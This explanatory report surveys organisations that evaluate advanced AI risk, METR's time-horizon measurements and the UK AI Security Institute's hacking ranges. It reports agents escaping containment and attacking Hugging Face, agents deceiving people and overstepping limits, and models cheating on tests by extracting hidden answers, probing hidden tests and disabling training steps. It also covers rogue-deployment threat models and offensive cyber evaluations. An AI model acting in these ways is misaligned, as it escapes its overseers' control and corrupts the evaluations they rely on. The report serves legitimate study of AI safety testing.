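# The main programmes of organisations working on advanced AI risk, and how critics characterise them

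## The organisations, their programmes and their critics

A small field of organisations tries to find out how dangerous the most capable AI systems are, and to make them less dangerous. Some are nonprofits that test the systems. Others are government institutes, teams inside the companies that build the systems, or policy institutes that may do no testing. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, head of the policy nonprofit Fathom, estimated that a few dozen organisations worldwide do this testing. Their findings affect which models (trained AI systems, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude) reach the public and under what restrictions. Since September 2026 they have also had to stand in for regulation that the United States has not passed, though few of them have enough staff to do so.

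### The harms in view

The most obvious danger is misuse. A model with enough knowledge of biology or software flaws could help many people at once to make weapons or break into computer networks.

Loss of control is a stranger worry, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. It became easier to picture in July 2026, when agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves) belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, escaped their closed environment. They found an unauthorised way to exchange messages and spent several days attacking Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, as Business Standard reported.

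The remaining worry is pace. If AI systems come to do most of the research needed to build better ones, each generation could arrive sooner than the last, leaving testers and governments less and less time to examine it. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement.

People in the field weigh these dangers very differently. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 specialists, held between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven accepted, to some degree, the scenario in which an AI system with the wrong goals seizes control of the world, and two rejected it. Some feared slower damage, such as extreme inequality or the decay of human institutions. Four thought a very sudden acceleration likely and one thought it unlikely. The sample was small and all 17 already took the possibility of existential catastrophe somewhat seriously, so opinion among AI researchers in general is presumably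 even more varied.

### Who does the work

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, pronounced "meter") is the best known of the nonprofit evaluators. It measures how much AI agents can do without human help and studies whether they could escape their developers' control. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model appears to comply while covertly pursuing an aim its developers did not intend. SecureBio tests what models can do in biology, Redwood Research focuses on loss of control, Palisade Research studies the capabilities of AI systems, and Transluce examines how models behave. Transluce's head of governance also chairs the evaluators' industry group, the AI Evaluator Forum. A few for-profit firms also do evaluations, including the start-up Vals AI and the consultancy Accenture.

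The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's science and technology department, tests models for dangerous abilities such as hacking. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. In October 2026 the government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because President Trump had directed federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) explains. Its official role is to be the industry's main point of contact in government for testing, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page.

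The companies also test their own models. At Anthropic, the maker of Claude, a group called the Frontier Red Team does some of this testing. A Wall Street Journal article, which ran in Estonian as *AI-teadlased arvutitest apokalüptilisi stsenaariume välja võlumas*, describes one of the team's leaders, Newton Cheng, sending out a thousand copies of an AI program, each with orders to break into a different simulated target and steal data. Company teams have access to a model earlier and for longer than anyone outside, but they work for the firm that wants to sell it.

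Policy institutes work on rules and institutions. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began at Oxford, studies how governments and companies might manage AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a much larger version of the US testing centre, with its own high-security computing facilities. Fathom wants governments to license independent bodies to check AI companies, and helped draft language for a bill on those lines that two members of Congress introduced in July 2026.

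### From ARC Evals to the White House accord

METR began with one person, Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI in the summer of 2022 partly because she thought a neutral outside body should be developing tests. She said in TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* that she had also been one of OpenAI's more openly critical employees and expected to argue for safety more effectively from outside. Her project started as ARC Evals, part of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. According to METR's *Updates*, it became independent under its present name in December 2023.

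In November 2023 the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute that month. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said that AI companies could not mark their own homework. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, more governments agreed to set up institutes, and several leading companies signed commitments that included support for outside testing. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) compares this history with the origins of steam-boiler inspection in Germany.

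Britain and America soon dropped the word "safety" from the names of their institutes. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and observers took the change to mean that it would not work on issues such as algorithmic bias. In June 2025 the American institute became CAISI, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* described as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". CAISI continued to test models, and by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as reported by Edwards (2026) in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*.

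A month later administration officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that by November the centre had no permanent leader and, according to former officials, its staff had been told to report informally to a White House office. On 24 November the agency did invite comments on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is how much better people do a task with AI help than without it. The guide covers evaluation methods and contains no findings about any particular model.

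While the American centre went quiet, demand for outside testers rose sharply. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI brought in METR staff to investigate. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of the most advanced models and pledged to place outside evaluators inside his company. OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies agreed a one-page accord at the White House. The companies promised "four layers of controls and audits", including an audit by an external firm, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

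### Size and money

METR said in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. CNBC (2026) reported that METR's tax filing showed $13.6 million in contributions for all of 2024. The two figures are not fully comparable, since donors may pay out commitments over several years, but the increase is still large. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR had told donors that each of its three lines of work could use about $5 million in the coming year.

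Staff numbers have grown far more slowly. METR had 20 employees in early 2024 and still had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October 2026. Barnes has said that the shortage is of talent, not money, and METR has advertised salaries of up to $503,000. Private capital has also begun to come in. Vals AI, which has about 30 employees, announced a $40 million funding round in August.

The American centre's allocation is $10 million a year, which the Associated Press puts at about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives. That implies a British budget of roughly $80 million, though Britain has far fewer leading AI companies to examine.

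Taxpayers fund the institutes and the companies fund their own teams, but the nonprofits get much of their money from philanthropy, which makes funding a more awkward question for them. The Audacious Project, a collaborative of donors, raised about $38 million for a joint programme of METR and the research institute RAND, including about $17 million for METR's work, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). Coefficient Giving, a large foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, runs a fund for work on transformative AI. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists it alongside smaller grant-makers, including one that started in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism and gives individuals and new projects between $5,000 and $200,000. Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement that has funded and staffed much of the work on advanced AI risk, and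 critics have emphasised this connection. METR states in *Why donate?* that it does not accept donations from employees of the leading AI companies.

### From a test to a decision

Evaluators run two sorts of test, and confusing them causes a lot of needless argument. Capability evaluations test what an AI system can do, especially things that could cause serious harm, while behavioural evaluations test what it tends to do in a given situation. For example, to test whether a model can hack, an evaluator tells it to break into something and gives it good tools. The developer often weakens or removes the model's safeguards first, because the evaluator wants to see the most the model can do. To test its behaviour, the evaluator gives the model an ordinary job and watches whether it breaks into anything without being asked.

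In its Frontier Risk Report, summarised in its *Progress Report* (2026), METR used evidence about both capabilities and behaviour to assess whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. To test capabilities, METR set the agents tasks such as recreating a complex program without seeing its source code. They could finish some jobs that would take a person weeks, but did much worse on tasks that called for stealth or strategic judgement. To study behaviour, METR gathered incidents from company reports and cases of cheating in its own tests. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

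METR concluded that the agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively looking. It needed evidence about both ability and motive because an agent that can escape but never tries, or keeps trying but always fails, is a fairly mild problem.

In principle, test results inform release decisions as follows. A company states in advance, in a frontier safety policy, which measured capabilities call for which safeguards. It then tests a new model in-house, sometimes with outsiders as well. If the model is very good at hacking or biology, developers may make it refuse certain requests from the general public and then test it again. Testing and fixes continue until the company decides whether to release the model. If the tests reveal lying or unauthorised actions, the company may disclose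 the behaviour or postpone the release. It usually publishes some of the results in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model.

The company makes all of those choices. NPR found that no law yet requires outside evaluation, and the European Union's AI Act only recommends it. Testing can also be rushed. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model before release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and then got only four. An independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, according to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted. Results from four days of testing may be sound, but they give little information about anything the testers had no time to try.

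METR has a more fundamental objection to the scheme. It argued in January 2025 that a model can be dangerous before its public release, because the company is already using it internally. Tests timed to a product launch come too late for that danger, so the Frontier Risk Report covered whole companies over a period rather than one model just before its release.

### The critics

The critics of all this work fall into five groups, some of which would be unhappy to share a list:

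- Measurement specialists doubt that the tests measure what evaluators say they measure; Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that nobody has worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively.
- Those who put present harms first, such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, hold that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from people whom existing systems already hurt.
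- Those who expect AI to spread like earlier technologies, among them the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, think that its effects will take decades to work through the economy and that ordinary institutions can adapt along the way.
- Opponents of regulation in industry and politics see testing as a brake on progress: the venture capitalist David Sacks, a White House adviser, has warned that an overzealous process could slow deployment, and Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", as noted in Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.
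- Those who want development stopped find the programmes too weak, since a test does nothing to prevent a company from building the next system; Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a legal ban on superintelligence, and a group including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio called in October 2025 for a prohibition until the public wants the technology and science has found a safe way to it, as reported in Romanian by Mediafax's *Practicile de siguranță ale companiilor de inteligență artificială nu respectă standardele globale*.

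Some of the sharpest criticism comes from people who do the work. The specialists interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* were asked what mistakes their own movement had made. They reached no consensus, but mentioned insularity, too much reliance on theoretical argument, and support for leading AI companies that had helped to set off a race. Barnes warned in 2024 that governments and companies might be relying entirely on safety tests that did not yet exist. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that models are becoming so aware of their situation that developers are losing the ability to test how the models act when they believe nobody is watching or controlling them. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very hard to know whether a result holds outside the test setting. He nevertheless thinks testing has produced fairly strong evidence that when current systems cheat at a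 task, they are not doing so to pursue a long-term goal beyond that task.

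## METR's measure of how long a task AI agents can complete

A graph that METR first published in March 2025 is the capability evaluation that people outside the field are most likely to have seen. It plots AI models' time horizons against their release dates. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Human time is used only to measure difficulty. A model with a two-hour horizon at the 50% rate completes about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person two hours, typically several times faster than the person would.

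METR wanted a measure that would stay useful as models improve. Most benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems) stop being informative once the best models solve nearly all the problems, which happens sooner with each new benchmark. Scores on different benchmarks are also hard to compare. Measuring tasks by how many hours they take humans gives a single scale that can cover both very weak and very strong models.

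### From stopwatch to curve

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) began with 170 tasks, most of them software work. Sixty-six are steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out the script from a list of four file names. Most of the others take between a minute and 30 hours. In one task of about an hour, the person has to infer from examples how to convert data from one format to another, and write a Python program that does it. Seven of the tasks are machine learning research problems, each rated at eight hours. Every task is self-contained, and a computer can mark the answer.

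METR then hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and timed them on the tasks. It collected more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary mean. METR had no timings for 21 tasks, so its researchers estimated their lengths.

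METR then has each model attempt each task about eight times. The model works inside a scaffold, a program that lets it run commands and see the results. METR scores every attempt as a pass or a fail. For tasks with a graded score, it sets the pass mark at roughly what the human professionals achieved.

The last step turns passes and fails into a horizon. METR assumes that a model's chance of success falls with task length along an S-shaped logistic curve:

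P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, and σ(0) is one half. METR fits h and β to each model's results, giving less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks.

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on the original suite, according to the news site The Decoder. Newer models score much higher, but these figures illustrate the arithmetic. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so β × log₂(289/27) must equal the natural logarithm of 4. This gives 3.42β = 1.39, so β is about 0.4. For a one-hour task, log₂(289/60) is 2.27. Multiplying by β gives 0.92, so the estimated chance of success is σ(0.92), or about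 71%. For a 16-hour task, the same steps give about 33%.

The curve is gentle, with each doubling of task length cutting the odds of success by only about a third. Opus 4.5 had a headline time horizon of nearly five hours, but by this curve it would fail almost 30% of one-hour tasks and complete a third of 16-hour tasks.

### The trend and its revisions

METR's famous graph plots h on a logarithmic scale against release date, with a straight line fitted to the points. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days, or roughly seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate.

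METR (2026) revised the suite in January, raising it to 228 tasks and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Over the whole period the doubling time stayed where it was, partly because the figures for the oldest models came from the first suite. For recent models it got shorter:

| Models released | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, revised suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
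| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Some of that speed-up came from the change of tasks. On the revised suite, the measured time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. This made growth between them look faster, though the models themselves had not changed. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

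The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) give another reason for caution about the steep stretch. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* estimates from the data how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes humans, instead of assuming that each doubling of that time adds the same difficulty. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty hardly rises. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. The leading models' time horizons passed through this range between GPT-4, at under four minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at an hour, so some of the apparent acceleration in 2024 presumably occurred because the longer tasks were hardly more difficult. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth itself.

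In March METR corrected a mistake in the curve fitting. The software penalised steep curves, which made all the curves slightly too shallow and inflated the 50% horizons of strong models. The fix lowered recent results by up to 20%. METR (2026) also tested how much other reasonable choices would change the results, mostly using Claude Opus 4.6, then the top model, with a horizon of about 12 hours. When the analyst, Alexander Barry, left out the publicly available tasks, its horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes.

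In a second experiment, Barry treated Opus 4.6 as if it had passed every task under 15 minutes. Its horizon fell to nine hours, even though this was better than its real performance. The drop occurred because occasional failures on very easy tasks make the logistic curve shallower, which extends it far into long tasks, where there are few results to correct it. Most of these variations stayed inside METR's published confidence intervals, which were already very wide. For Opus 4.5, the first interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours.

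### When the tasks ran out

A test can measure a model's ability only if the model fails some of the tasks. METR's revised suite has no task longer than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the graph in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

The next problem was cheating. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run on its standard scaffold. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it put code in its interim submissions to expose the hidden tests. METR (2026) estimated the horizon in three ways. Counting cheating as failure, its usual rule, gave 11.3 hours, while counting it as success gave more than 270 hours.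 Excluding the affected attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, but removed all the data on several long tasks.

None of the three is the correct choice, because a model that cheats might or might not have solved the task honestly. METR considered none of the figures robust. It based its safety conclusion instead on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, from which it judged that Sol was not far ahead of other models.

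METR continued to assess new models, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September, according to its list of risk assessments. On 20 November it published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and others with no clear right answer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities continue to grow exponentially, but the models did worse at tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

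That pattern fits the way companies train their models. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and gets rewarded for success, works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. METR's original suite consists of such tasks. Sayash Kapoor, one of the field's critics, welcomed the more creative tests and said the weak results on open-ended work did not surprise him.

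### How much a 50% success rate is worth

Many readers object to the 50% success threshold. An agent that fails half its tasks is of little use where nobody checks its work. A bank, for example, would not let such an agent move customers' money. Thomas Kwa, a lead author of the original paper, concedes in a clarification for METR (2026) that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more before they are worth automating, and that a horizon of several hours does not mean people can hand over every shorter task. A programmer who reviews each result and discards the failures may still find a 50% success rate very valuable.

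METR also reports an 80% horizon, but says its current tasks don't allow it to measure horizons at much higher success rates. Kwa estimates that a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. Almost none of them could be faulty, because if 2% of the tasks were broken, every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of completing a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which then had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of its unreliability therefore came from differences between tasks. That may be good news for a user who learns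 which tasks it can do, though the horizon doesn't identify them.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* makes the opposite complaint about the 50% success threshold. It proposes comparing models with the reliability that people achieve, and finds much steeper growth on that measure. This complaint has some merit. In the original study, people succeeded in only 286 of their 558 attempts at the longer tasks. METR excluded the failed attempts when calculating task lengths, because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. Still, it is odd to call a model unreliable for failing half the time when paid professionals did about as badly at the same work.

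### Whose time, and on which tasks

The task lengths are based on the work of a fairly small number of people. Those 286 successes were spread across about a hundred tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian found that 29% of task lengths in the revised suite were experts' estimates. Barry calculated that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. Errors of that size probably make the longest tasks look longer than they are. Correcting for them might cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25–40%, though he stressed that this was very uncertain.

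Which people are timed matters even more than how many. Kwa and colleagues timed contractors and regular maintainers on real fixes to METR's own software, and the contractors, who didn't know the code, took 5 to 18 times as long. METR's timings come from people who are similarly new to the work, so it advises reading a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire two hours. If the same ratio held elsewhere, someone who knew the project might finish that task in 7 to 24 minutes.

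Errors like these mostly do not spoil the trend. If every task is half as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon halves and the doubling time stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human timings through the whole calculation, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. Individual horizons were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%. The check is a pseudonymous forum post with code written mostly by AI, but its results agree with what METR had argued from the start, that the slope of the trend is more reliable than any single model's horizon.

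If METR has misjudged how much time people need for the long tasks, its estimates for the newest models are also wrong, because the long tasks affect only those estimates. Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that this could distort the acceleration measured in 2025. Only 5 of the 31 long tasks have been timed, so nobody outside METR can rule this out.

Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messy and clean ones. METR later found a similar rate of improvement in several other domains, although the starting points differed widely. Horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, and Kwa estimated that one 2025 model had a horizon of about two minutes for making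 coffee in the real world. The UK AI Security Institute has applied the same idea to hacking.

Automatic marking also makes the models look more capable than they are. METR's *Notes* describes a March 2026 study in which the maintainers of software projects reviewed changes written by AI agents. All the changes had passed the automatic tests in a popular benchmark, but the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them.

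### From a graph to a forecast

Much of the dispute is about how other people use the graph. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes optimists using it to claim that machines will soon be able to do most skilled human work, while people worried about safety use it as evidence of approaching catastrophe. Some chief executives have changed their strategy because they expect AI to replace whole departments. METR's tasks do not measure any of these outcomes. The journalist Derek Thompson notes that Sydney Von Arx, who works at METR, has said people are reading too much into the graph in "a bunch of ways".

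A typical example is the online post *METR Time Horizons*, which suggested after the January revision that the faster doubling times put artificial general intelligence about three years away, even though its author expected growth to slow again within a year or two. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had already objected to this sort of enthusiasm in 2025, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, written with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. He thought only some of the graph made sense and warned that a graph can be intriguing without meaning very much. Several essayists, including Nathan Witkin, have since published critiques.

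*How to game the METR plot* argues that, once METR has assumed a logistic curve, a new model needs to solve only one more task to land on the existing trend line. A commenter agreed that the latest measurements were noisy and easy to game, but pointed to six years of earlier results and to similar trends in other data. The commenter is more convincing on the trend, because a few extra tasks cannot explain a rise from two seconds to several hours. The post is right about single points near the top of the scale, because a company that wanted a good score would know which few tasks to practise.

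Kwa argues that the horizon doubled every six or seven months over the long run and that, if that trend continues, it would reach one month of work (167 hours) in about 2030. He is much less comfortable extrapolating beyond that. Projects that last for months usually involve other people, and METR's suite had no tasks that involved interacting with a human, so it is unclear what a three-year horizon would mean. He also points to a model by AI Futures, a forecasting group, in which one poorly known number determines whether each doubling comes more easily than the last. Changing that number can move the arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

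The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that the length of the real tasks OpenAI's agents could handle with 80% success grew dramatically more slowly between June and October 2026 than the graph's extrapolations or the *AI 2027* scenario would predict. Five months is a short period, and such data reflect employees' habits and trust as well as the agents' ability, because employees choose which jobs to give an agent. Even so, the data come from real work, unlike METR's original suite, and anyone who uses the graph to predict when AI will take over research needs to explain the gap.

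### Developers at work

METR had found this gap in its own research. In early 2025, it recruited 16 experienced open-source developers to complete 246 tasks (according to a METR progress report) on projects they already knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, though they believed it had made them faster. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* discusses this result alongside the rising time horizons.

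That finding reflects the early-2025 models the developers were using. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best available, had a time horizon of about an hour. METR started a second trial later that year, but many developers no longer wanted to do any of their work without AI, so they stayed away or held back the tasks on which they most wanted its help. In February 2026, METR reported that the raw results leaned towards a speed-up but were unreliable for this reason.

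The trials give reason not to convert benchmark results into hours saved. A model that could do tasks that take a newcomer an hour did not, on average, help developers who knew their own code. The slowdown does not carry over to 2026, when some similar developers were unwilling to give up the tools. METR has since surveyed 349 technical workers, who reported that AI had raised the value of their work by a median of between 1.4 and 2 times. METR advises scepticism about the size of that figure, and the first trial supports this, because its developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. The same caution applies to estimates for whole companies, such as METR's suggestion in November 2026 that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic.

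### Counting money instead of hours

In 2026 METR proposed a different measure, the expenditure horizon, which is the sum at which spending on an AI agent and spending on a human expert produce the same improvement. Agents tend to find cheap improvements quickly and then stall, while people keep making progress as the budget grows, so agents are better value below that sum and people are better value above it. The measure has no pass mark, and it includes the cost of experiments, which can exceed the cost of labour.

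The first trial used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024 volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR estimated their labour from interviews with two leading contributors and separate estimates by an AI model, which both suggested about 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed. At $150 an hour, each 1% gain cost roughly $2,500, though METR regards the figure as very uncertain.

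METR then gave several models up to $10,000 a run to improve on a record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no verified improvement, while GPT-5.5 improved on the record by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, compared with about $250,000 of human effort over the whole contest. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, but called most of them parameter tweaking. The models also cheated again, for instance by switching off parts of the training just before the finish.

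These results come from a single contest in which volunteers had already found many of the improvements, and from models that newer ones have surpassed. The agents also worked alone. People who know when to use an agent and when to do the work themselves should do better than either agents or people alone, but METR's earlier trials are a reason not to assume this. METR says a controlled experiment in which the same researchers work with and without AI could test it, but would be hard to organise.

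## The UK AI Security Institute's tests of hacking ability

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the leading government programme for testing advanced AI and dates from the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. Its mission, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks. AISI had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024 and had studied more than 30 of the most capable AI systems by the end of 2025. Its budget appears to be roughly $80 million a year. It also leads a grant programme that had raised £27 million by February 2026 for outside research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend).

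At the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. He wanted it to concentrate on AI's role in weapons, cyber-attacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the science and technology department and moved the institute to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

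AISI has no legal power to demand a model or to block its release. It describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations", and has since announced partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The companies even let AISI switch off their cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block help with attacks.

### Inside a cyber range

AISI's simpler hacking tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to find a weakness in a system and retrieve hidden data. Before April 2025, no model could complete an expert-level challenge. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* by AISI. But each challenge tests only one skill, whereas a real attack on a company requires dozens of steps across many machines.

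AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent attacks from start to finish. The best known, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network with weak security. The agent starts with some access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking complete control of it. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a human about 20 hours. It records how many steps the agent completes in each attempt and how many attempts reach the end. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write.

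In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Opus 4.6, until then the best model on this range, completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and became the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon also finished in 3 of 10. AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10.

With only ten attempts, luck alone would produce a gap that wide about a quarter of the time if the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally able. But the newer version probably was better, because it also finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had previously completed that range, which involves industrial control systems. The earlier version's failure on it had been hard to interpret, because the model got stuck on the ordinary office computers and its ability to attack industrial equipment was barely tested.

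### How quickly the ability is growing

AISI had only two ranges at that point, too few to measure a trend. To measure trends, it uses its collection of short, self-contained hacking tasks and METR's time-horizon method, with a success threshold of 80%. Human experts have been timed on more than a third of the tasks, and AISI uses expert estimates for the rest. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, could do tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

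In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months. Over a year, the slower rate multiplies the horizon by a little under three and the faster one by almost six. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether these results are part of a new, faster trend or an isolated jump.

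AISI acknowledges that these figures are uncertain. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, few people have been timed on those six, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, so the tests can no longer show where either model would start to fail. METR had the same problem with its software tasks.

The models achieved these results with only 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of the allowance on the ranges. AISI sets this cap to keep results comparable over the years. Without it, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The cap also affects the trend, because newer models gain more from a larger allowance, and AISI later found that raising such caps changes how fast the leading models appear to improve. The 4.7-month doubling time therefore applies to models with a small,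 fixed token allowance, a limit that a well-funded attacker would not keep to.

The estimate is more robust in some respects. Leaving out any single model keeps the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and AISI gets 4.2 months when it applies a similar calculation to METR's software results. AISI calls its fitted curve "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law", which seems right given that the estimate nearly halved in three months. The evidence that hacking ability doubles within months rather than years is much stronger than the evidence for any particular number of months.

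### Zero Energy

With its old ranges nearly exhausted, AISI spent five months building a harder one with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on computer security. The new range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI tried to make this network secure and, unlike in the earlier ranges, did not plant a route to the goal for the agent to find. To succeed, a model had to retrieve a particular administrator's credential.

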